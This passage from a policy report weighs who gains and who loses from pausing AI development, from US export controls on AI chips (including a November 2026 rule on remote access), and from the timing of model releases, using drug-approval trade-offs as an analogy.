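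| Plan A | Buyers of robots and computing power, AI companies that have to reveal their research, and countries that hoped to catch up | Everyone, and first of all people caught in a war between the racing countries |
| Waiting period | Frontier companies and their investors, and patients who wait a few months longer for a treatment | Everyone, though a few months may not be enough to save them |

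These groups aren't equally able to bear a loss. An investor can spread money across many industries before a halt begins, but a patient with a year to live has no similar way to limit the loss. Poorer countries may have the most to gain from cheap medical advice and teaching, yet they have almost no influence over these proposals.

Some people would gain from an unnecessary halt. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his greatest worry about AI is losing his job. If self-driving trucks would replace him, as he fears, a long halt would protect his wages, but businesses and shoppers would pay more for deliveries. Smaller AI firms could gain from Amodei's waiting period, because it would slow only the companies ahead of them.

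The design of a halt also affects who loses from it. In one version from the AI Futures Project, a company would have to use all its computing power to serve outside customers with existing models. It couldn't train better ones, but it would keep earning money, and hospitals and offices would keep the AI they already use. A ban that also covered existing models would take away both that income and that AI.

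Plan A's limits on robots would cost more. In its scenario for 2032, a permit for a single robot costs about $200,000. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, predicts that this would slow economic growth significantly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." GDP could double every year even during the slowdown, according to the summary of the podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If that forecast is right, an unnecessary Plan A would leave people much richer than today, but less rich than they could have been.

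### How much safety a delay has to buy

Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he reasons, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure suits someone who cares mostly about future generations, and the higher one someone who counts only people alive today. The table applies his two rates to delays of different lengths.

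| Delay | Reduction needed if only people alive today count | Reduction needed if future generations outweigh everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (the waiting period) | 0.3 points | 0.04 points |
| 2 years (a guess at the Sanders–Casar pause) | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 years (Plan A, if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030) | 7 points | 1 point |
| 30 years (a long treaty) | 20 points | 3 points |

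The middle column overstates the harm of waiting, because no technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the reductions needed would be about a tenth as large.

The last row shows why people who agree on the method can disagree about a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so a 20-point reduction in that risk seems modest to them. If someone puts the risk at 10%, even a treaty that works perfectly can't reduce it by 20 points. That person could still support a 30-year treaty for the sake of future generations, but would be asking people alive today to make sacrifices for it.

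Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily pass this test, but he is less sure about decades. He criticises advocates who would keep a halt in place until someone proves that AI is safe, or who support one at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. He also argues that opponents who admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but reject one anyway, are in effect planning to die if a slowdown turns out to be necessary.

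The AI Futures Project's own example involves a far larger reduction in risk than any in the table. In it, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent AI takeover, and slowing down as much as Chinese competition allows cuts this to 40%. If three companies share that 40% risk, each could run a risk of about 1% per month for roughly a year and a half. The group made these numbers up for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The example still shows how much danger even supporters of a slowdown might accept on everyone else's behalf if China won't join.

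### Whether development would restart

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is "minuscule" compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI by accident, which she considers the less harmful mistake. She compares refusing to halt AI for fear that it would never restart to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out, in case you can never get warm again. She thinks a halted industry is unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful.

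The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the same forum. wolajacy argues that AI has advanced so quickly because investors keep putting in more money, partly because other investors do. A pause would break that momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a period when funding is scarce. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would eventually die without it.

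Investors would probably leave during a long halt. Losing their money could easily turn a one-year pause into a delay of several years, but it is unlikely to end AI development forever. Research funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and AI recovered both times. Today's published methods would survive another collapse, and companies that kept selling existing models would still have customers.

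Laws are a more plausible way for a halt to become permanent, and history offers examples on both sides:

- Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them the next year under safety guidelines.
- The US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017.
- The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.
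- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, but no reactor went through its whole licensing process and started operating until 2023. High building costs were partly to blame.

This sample is small and hand-picked, but the short halts had a review or new guidelines planned from the start, while the supersonic ban had no end date. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds many more cases in which people delayed or gave up promising technologies, argues that historians probably miss others, and concludes that restraint is more feasible than people think. This record should worry Grace's critics even more, because some of the restraint lasted.

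The wording of a moratorium can make it hard to end. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a separate bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress were deadlocked, the halt would continue, whereas a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would let building resume.

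A halt between rival countries would be especially hard to lift. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator and trust it to keep them from competitors. Carlsmith doubts that this would work internationally, because American officials would expect any Chinese inspector to pass American methods to Beijing. The two governments might agree to stop, then find that neither will reveal enough to prove it can safely start again. Plan A would make research public to avoid this. Even so, Plan A predicts that the treaty will eventually fall apart, according to a comment in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*.

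Grace doesn't need to be certain that development would restart. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without a halt and 10% with one, and that losing superintelligence forever would be as bad as extinction. The halt is then worth it if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%. If losing superintelligence would be only half as bad, the limit rises to 25%. A person who thinks humanity could live well without superintelligence would hardly worry about permanence. Much of this dispute is therefore about how good life would be without the technology.

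### Concentrated power and other side effects

Dan Hendrycks, who helped devise the deterrence plan based on sabotage, called for a pause in frontier training on a panel in November 2026. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

Carlsmith's figures suggest that Hodak's warning applies more to long bans than to short ones. Governments can monitor advanced chips fairly easily, because a few companies make them and large data centres use a lot of electricity, but algorithms are harder to monitor. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about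 four and a half. Progress might be slower during a halt, but a government that wanted a ban to last for decades would eventually have to monitor what researchers think about and write down, which Carlsmith finds extremely scary.

His greatest concern is that a halt could concentrate power. An ordinary domestic regulator doesn't worry him much, since it can oversee a technology without building it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with planes. The risk grows if countries merge their AI work into a single project, or if one country becomes strong enough to force everyone else to stop. Whoever ran the project or the enforcement could gain unchecked power, and ordinary people would live under it even if the danger that prompted the halt had been imaginary.

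Carlsmith also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, either because only the democracies slow down or because a halt gives everyone else time to catch up. He thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this.

Racing could concentrate power too. Carlsmith still supports serious work on restraint, and he thinks a coalition of countries could gain at least a few years by monitoring chips. But he expects that as evidence accumulates, the downsides of halting could make some halts a mistake even while AI still poses a significant risk.

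### What people say they want

In an autumn 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Both Democrats and Republicans were worried about its speed.

The fear of falling behind China has much more influence in Washington than among the public. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

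A September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. These answers fit Amodei's waiting period better than a decades-long treaty. But it is easy to say AI is moving too fast when the question doesn't mention that slowing it could delay cures or shrink pension funds.

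Many people inside the industry also want the option to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Because they chose to sign, they may not represent their colleagues, but many of them would presumably lose money in a long halt.

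Americans' views on AI aren't typical of the world. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't ask whether AI development should slow down. Still, a halt that suited American voters could impose an unwanted delay on people elsewhere, just as an American race to develop AI imposes an unwanted risk on them.

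### Towns that vote against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local ballot measures that would restrict the construction of data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

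Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The cause has united people who agree on little else. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, are on the same side, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A town can be right to refuse a data centre even if the world would be better off with it. Suppose a centre would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million users, or $1 billion in total. It would cost each of the town's 10,000 residents $2,000 a year in higher bills, noise and lost water, or $20 million. The users would gain fifty times as much as the residents would lose, but most of them live somewhere else and can't vote in the town. The company could make the centre worthwhile for the town by paying the residents more than $20 million a year, or just over 2% of what the centre is worth to its users.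 Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, already gets a large share of its budget from taxing them.

Local votes are a poor way to protect people from dangerous AI. If one town refuses a data center, the company can build it in another, and the model will be just as dangerous. If enough towns refused, they could slow the whole industry without anyone deciding that it should. Patients in other countries might then wait longer for a treatment because those towns were worried about their water bills.

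## Export controls on AI chips: who pays for strict rules and for loose ones

A government can also slow AI in other countries while letting it continue at home. The United States does this with export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain AI chips to certain buyers. American rules cover most of the world's AI chips because Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them and its manufacturers rely on American technology.

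Licensing officials can't know what each buyer will do with the chips, so they look at features of the order, such as the chips' speed, their destination or the nationality of the buyer's parent company. It is a false alarm if they refuse a buyer who would have run a translation service, and a missed threat if they approve one who passes the chips to a hostile military or a barred AI developer.

Suppose 100 data-centre companies order chips, and 10 of them would supply barred developers. If officials only check the paperwork, they stop 3 of those 10 and 2 of the 90 harmless buyers. If they refuse anyone who can't prove who their customers are, they stop 9 of the 10 and 45 of the 90. The strict rule stops six more dangerous buyers and 43 more harmless ones, so it is worth having only if a missed threat does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. American officials make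 that judgment, but most of the buyers they refuse are foreign.

### From fast chips to rented ones

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data with each other more slowly and so fell just outside the limits. A year later the government changed the limits to cover these chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that officials expected to update the rules at least once a year.

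Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, nine months after the government blocked the H20. Officials would now consider each H200 order instead of presuming that they should refuse it. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips and send the exports for independent testing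 in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) also lists a 25% tariff and a cap on volume.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled some AI models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

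Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told them they still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023.

Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips they were barred from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on H100s in Malaysia as long as someone else owned them.

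### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. The rule controls the chips used to provide remote access, though news reports often describe it as treating the access itself as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. An owner who bought chips to serve other customers also needs a licence to switch to supplying these companies.

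The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster warn that data centres count together if their owners link them to share work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit. A weapons laboratory that needed only 300 chips would fall below the limit, though older controls on military use would still apply if the exporter knew who the user was.

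Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, whoever their customers are, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in another country. Subsidiaries of American companies don't need a licence if the exporter reports the sale. The rule on Chinese customers also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

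Press accounts disagree about when the rule took effect. The official text and Morrison Foerster's summary settle most of the dates, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline for shipments already in transit.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The Bureau files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The Bureau publishes the rule, which takes effect the same day |
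| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Last day for public comments |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the rule's effective date as 16 November, effective immediately, which is three days too early. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but that is only the grace period for existing data centres. Wong's *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (2026) gave an enforcement date of 1 December, which matches none of the deadlines.

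### What strict rules cost

Nvidia's filings show that the sudden H20 ban led it to take a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, for chips and materials it no longer expected to use. It also couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth of orders that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Those lost sales, about $10.5 billion in total, come to about 12% of what it sold in the two quarters together.

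Banning the H20 was unusually expensive for Nvidia because it had made the chip for China, though it later sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. Ordinary chips are much easier to sell to other customers, who have been waiting for them during most of the AI boom. In a shortage, a Malaysian buyer who is refused loses the chips, but Nvidia may lose almost nothing because it can sell them to a buyer in Texas, who gets them sooner.

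For suppliers in general, the best evidence comes from controls that predate the AI boom. In 2024 Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The controls reduced the suppliers' combined market value by about $130 billion, an average of $857 million each. Their profits and employment also fell, as did lending to them.

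The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. Crosignani and colleagues found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with ones in the United States or friendly countries. A company that fears a fine has reason to refuse buyers it is unsure about, so a rule can cause more false alarms than regulators intended.

Something similar seems to be happening in South-east Asia. Wong cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and a Bloomberg report that banks had frozen billions of dollars of loans for data centres linked to Chinese companies. The rule requires these buyers to get a licence but doesn't ban sales to them. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes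 the halt as temporary.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December. This figure overstates the lost profit because it counts the full value of the business. Some delayed deals may go ahead once officials grant licences, and American companies may rent the empty space.

The lenders and owners are easier to identify than the final losses. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) counts $48 billion of shared bank loans for the region's data centres since 2023. South-east Asian banks provided 31% of that, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. US private equity firms are also exposed because they own four of the ten largest operators, which they are considering selling.

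Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in the four South-east Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. So at least a third of the capacity, and perhaps two-thirds, has no Chinese owners or tenants. The owners of that capacity still need a licence for new chips unless they are American.

That exemption matters to countries that want their own AI industry. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could install next door without one. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) points out that the region attracted investment partly by offering to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Governments there spent public money on land, water and power lines for the data centres. They can send comments to the Bureau until January. If they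 tolerate evasion of the rule, the United States may restrict imports from them.

Chinese developers mainly lose the capacity to train models. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of this demand is for data centres in South-east Asia. Ordinary Chinese people will notice little at first, because their shopping and video apps mostly fall under the exemption for recommendation systems. But if Chinese models improve more slowly, people who use them for work or medical advice will have worse tools. So will people in other countries, since many Chinese companies let anyone download their models.

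### How many chips got through

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling and networking use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and 1 million chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

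Part of the SemiAnalysis estimate comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. But Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The gap shows that servers reach China indirectly, not that the trade is illegal, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell.

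Prices are better evidence. Servers that reach China from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If a typical server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, which would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate covers other years and routes, and relies heavily on data SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

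They also believe that the largest source of diverted chips is the United States. If so, the new licences for South-east Asia do not address the main source of diversion. Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China, but no court has found that it did. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

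The Treasury apparently worried more about acting too late, and the Commerce Department about provoking China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, had been too slow to act. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

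Chinese companies trained many of their best-known models on chips they had obtained legally. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asian data centres, which was also legal. But in February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

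Each of these examples counts as a missed threat only for someone who considers the developer itself a danger. A smuggled chip might run a weapons simulation or a tutoring app. No good public estimate exists of how many go to the Chinese military, so the 1.5 gigawatt figure is a much better measure of how badly the sorting works than of the harm.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued for loose controls, saying that American companies hold back their Chinese rivals by selling abroad. Buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips will buy Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers can spend the money on improving their products. If this is right, strict controls create a stronger competitor, and the United States eventually loses sales and influence.

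Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Revenue at Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, although from a very low base.

Chinese AI chips are still weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The gap depends on the type of calculation. Huawei's older 910C, which joins two processors in one package, reaches about 80% of an H100's speed on paper at one common kind of arithmetic. Training a large model also takes reliable software and fast connections between thousands of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

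Huawei's output is also small. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will have made fewer chips that year than SemiAnalysis thinks have leaked into China. McGuire, who favours strict controls, forecast in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have about 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia made, and that the share would fall to about 2% in 2027 as Nvidia grew faster.

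TSMC made some of Huawei's earlier processors in Taiwan, so they weren't evidence of Chinese chipmaking. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million processors from TSMC through other companies. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in China to use foreign factories this way.

China's main chipmaker, SMIC, can't expand quickly because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. AI companies have to share SMIC's limited capacity with phone and car companies. Restricting chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, but the machine restrictions stop them from serving those customers well. So far, the machine restrictions have had the stronger effect.

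Selling more chips might not have slowed China's efforts to make its own by much. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. When the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers were turning H200s away. A government that refuses foreign chips when it can get them will probably keep subsidising its own. The evidence so far covers only four years, and Huang's argument could still prove right over ten or fifteen if China also learns to make chipmaking machines.

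### Whose losses decide the verdict

The strict rule in the opening example was worth having only if approving a dangerous buyer caused more than about seven times as much loss as refusing a harmless one. The next table gives invented losses per buyer for three scopes, including two versions of the widest.

| Scope | Refusing a harmless buyer | Approving a dangerous buyer | Ratio | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
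| US security | $20 million | $1 billion | 50 | Strict |
| The US and its partners | $200 million | $1.2 billion | 6 | Loose |
| World, if controls buy time for safety | $300 million | $5 billion | 17 | Strict |
| World, if controls deepen the race | $300 million | $0.5 billion | 1.7 | Loose |

An assessment based only on US security leaves out almost all of the harm to foreign buyers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Someone who cares only about that lead would hardly mind a cancelled data centre in Johor, and would see even a small chance of helping the Chinese military as a good reason to refuse the export.

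American partners share some of the benefit, since a stronger Chinese military would endanger Japan and South Korea more than the United States. But these partners also pay a larger share of the cost. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, made about a third of its machine sales in China in 2025. ABC News reported that senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which would let American legislators impose losses on Dutch and Japanese companies.

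A world count adds Chinese users, and everyone who would suffer if advanced AI escaped control. It can support either rule.

The strongest argument for strict controls is that they give the leading companies time to make AI safer. Carlsmith cites a rate of algorithmic progress that halves computing needs every eight months. At that rate, China would need roughly two months to make up for losing all the computing it rents in South-east Asia, about 15% of its total, and three months if it lost everything it rents abroad. The delay could be longer for the largest training runs, since Chinese chips are worst at those. Two or three months would usefully extend an American lead of four to eight months.

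Controls could also help prepare for a later agreement. Data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their users, and inspectors checking a moratorium would need the same kind of records.

But the rule doesn't require American companies to spend the extra months on safety. If they use the time to build more powerful models at the same pace, the world gets little of this benefit. Anthropic's voluntary delay is a small sign that some of the time might go to safety, but Trump wants to stay ahead of China, which is a reason to doubt that much will.

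The best case against strict controls starts with how China sees them. The Chinese objection to Amodei's essay applies here too, since a country denied chips has little reason to slow down. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Garcia Herrero notes that the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January and that China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers everywhere need. If China restricted exports, factories in countries outside the dispute could run short.

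Controls may also destroy the leverage they depend on by pushing China to make its own chips. While China needs foreign chips, other countries can count many of them and offer more in exchange for restraint. If China eventually makes enough of its own, inspectors will have fewer outside records to check, and a joint slowdown will be harder to verify.

The case for using export controls to buy time is stronger for the next few years, because China can't yet replace the chips it loses. The controls become harder to justify the longer they last, especially if Washington offers nothing in return for Chinese restraint. A government that took costs to the whole world seriously would use the controls to bargain for a joint slowdown while China still needed the chips.

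Better sorting would help in every row of the table. One Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to detect whether they moved to a forbidden place. Suppose tracking let officials stop the same 9 dangerous buyers while refusing only 5 harmless ones instead of 45. Compared with checking paperwork, they would catch 6 more dangerous buyers and refuse only 3 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile even if a missed threat did only slightly more than half as much harm as a false alarm. However, officials can't tell from location data who is renting a chip, and foreign customers may not want them to know where their computers are. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down, and Nvidia said they didn't.

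## Releasing a model: who pays for caution and who pays for haste

Export controls limit who can build powerful models. Once a company has built one, somebody has to decide when to release it and who may use it. Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades, and the public blames them far more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, reporters can name some of the people it killed. But if the agency holds back a drug that works, patients die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (FEE, 2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA delays good drugs because it suffers more for approving bad ones.

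People harmed by delay sometimes organise against it. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and later that month the agency issued rules to speed up treatments for life-threatening diseases. The activists could organise because many of them had a diagnosis, whereas people whom a delayed AI model would have helped usually cannot know it.

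### How strict a drug trial should be

In drug approval, a missed threat is approving a useless or harmful drug, and a false alarm is rejecting a good one. (Trial designers call the missed threat a type I error, the reverse of Kaivanto's labels for AI.) Regulators usually allow a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would harm patients least. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit is too loose for that disease.

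An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives the method. They first measure how bad each disease is:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + patients)

A year with a mild disability counts for much less than a year with a severe one. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. On the same scale, the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. The average harm from a trial is then

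½ × (α × N × c₁ + n × c₁) + ½ × (β × N × c₂ + n × γ × N × c₂)

The first half applies if the drug is useless and the second if it works, each with an assumed probability of one half. α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a good one fails. N people have the disease, and n people take part in each arm of the trial. c₁ is the harm each patient suffers from side effects, and c₂ is the harm each suffers from going without a good drug, which is the severity of the disease. Larger trials lead to fewer mistakes but take longer, so patients lose a small share, γ, of a good drug's benefit for each person added to each arm. With γ at 0.00004, adding 1,000 people to each arm loses them 4% of that benefit.

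The best trial minimizes the total. The cost ratio below is c₂ / c₁, the harm to a patient from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed threat.

| Disease | Cost ratio | Patients in each arm | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 7 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 6.4 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 2.6 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
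| Ischaemic heart disease | 1.7 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.7 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Patients with pancreatic cancer have so few options that approving a useless drug does them little harm compared with rejecting a good one. The FDA has four programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that the agency also loosens its statistical threshold for approving them.

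The pancreatic figure depends heavily on the assumption that half of all tested drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would give a limit of about 4%, not much looser than the usual one. The calculation also leaves out the money insurers and taxpayers would spend on the extra useless drugs. It leaves out lawsuits too, which may worry a company's shareholders more than side effects worry a dying patient.

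### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The people who take a drug bear most of its risks, and they also benefit if it works, so a desperate patient can reasonably accept a trial that would let through 28% of useless drugs. An AI model can harm people who have never used it or agreed to its risks, such as the customers of a bank that criminals attack with its help.

Regulators also approve a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, so they can estimate a cost ratio. A general-purpose model has no fixed dose or use, so Kaivanto doubts that anyone can estimate this ratio for one. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add that many of AI's risks depend on how people use it and may become apparent only after release. Tests before release therefore can't find all of them, and regulatory sandboxes for general-purpose models have the same limitation.

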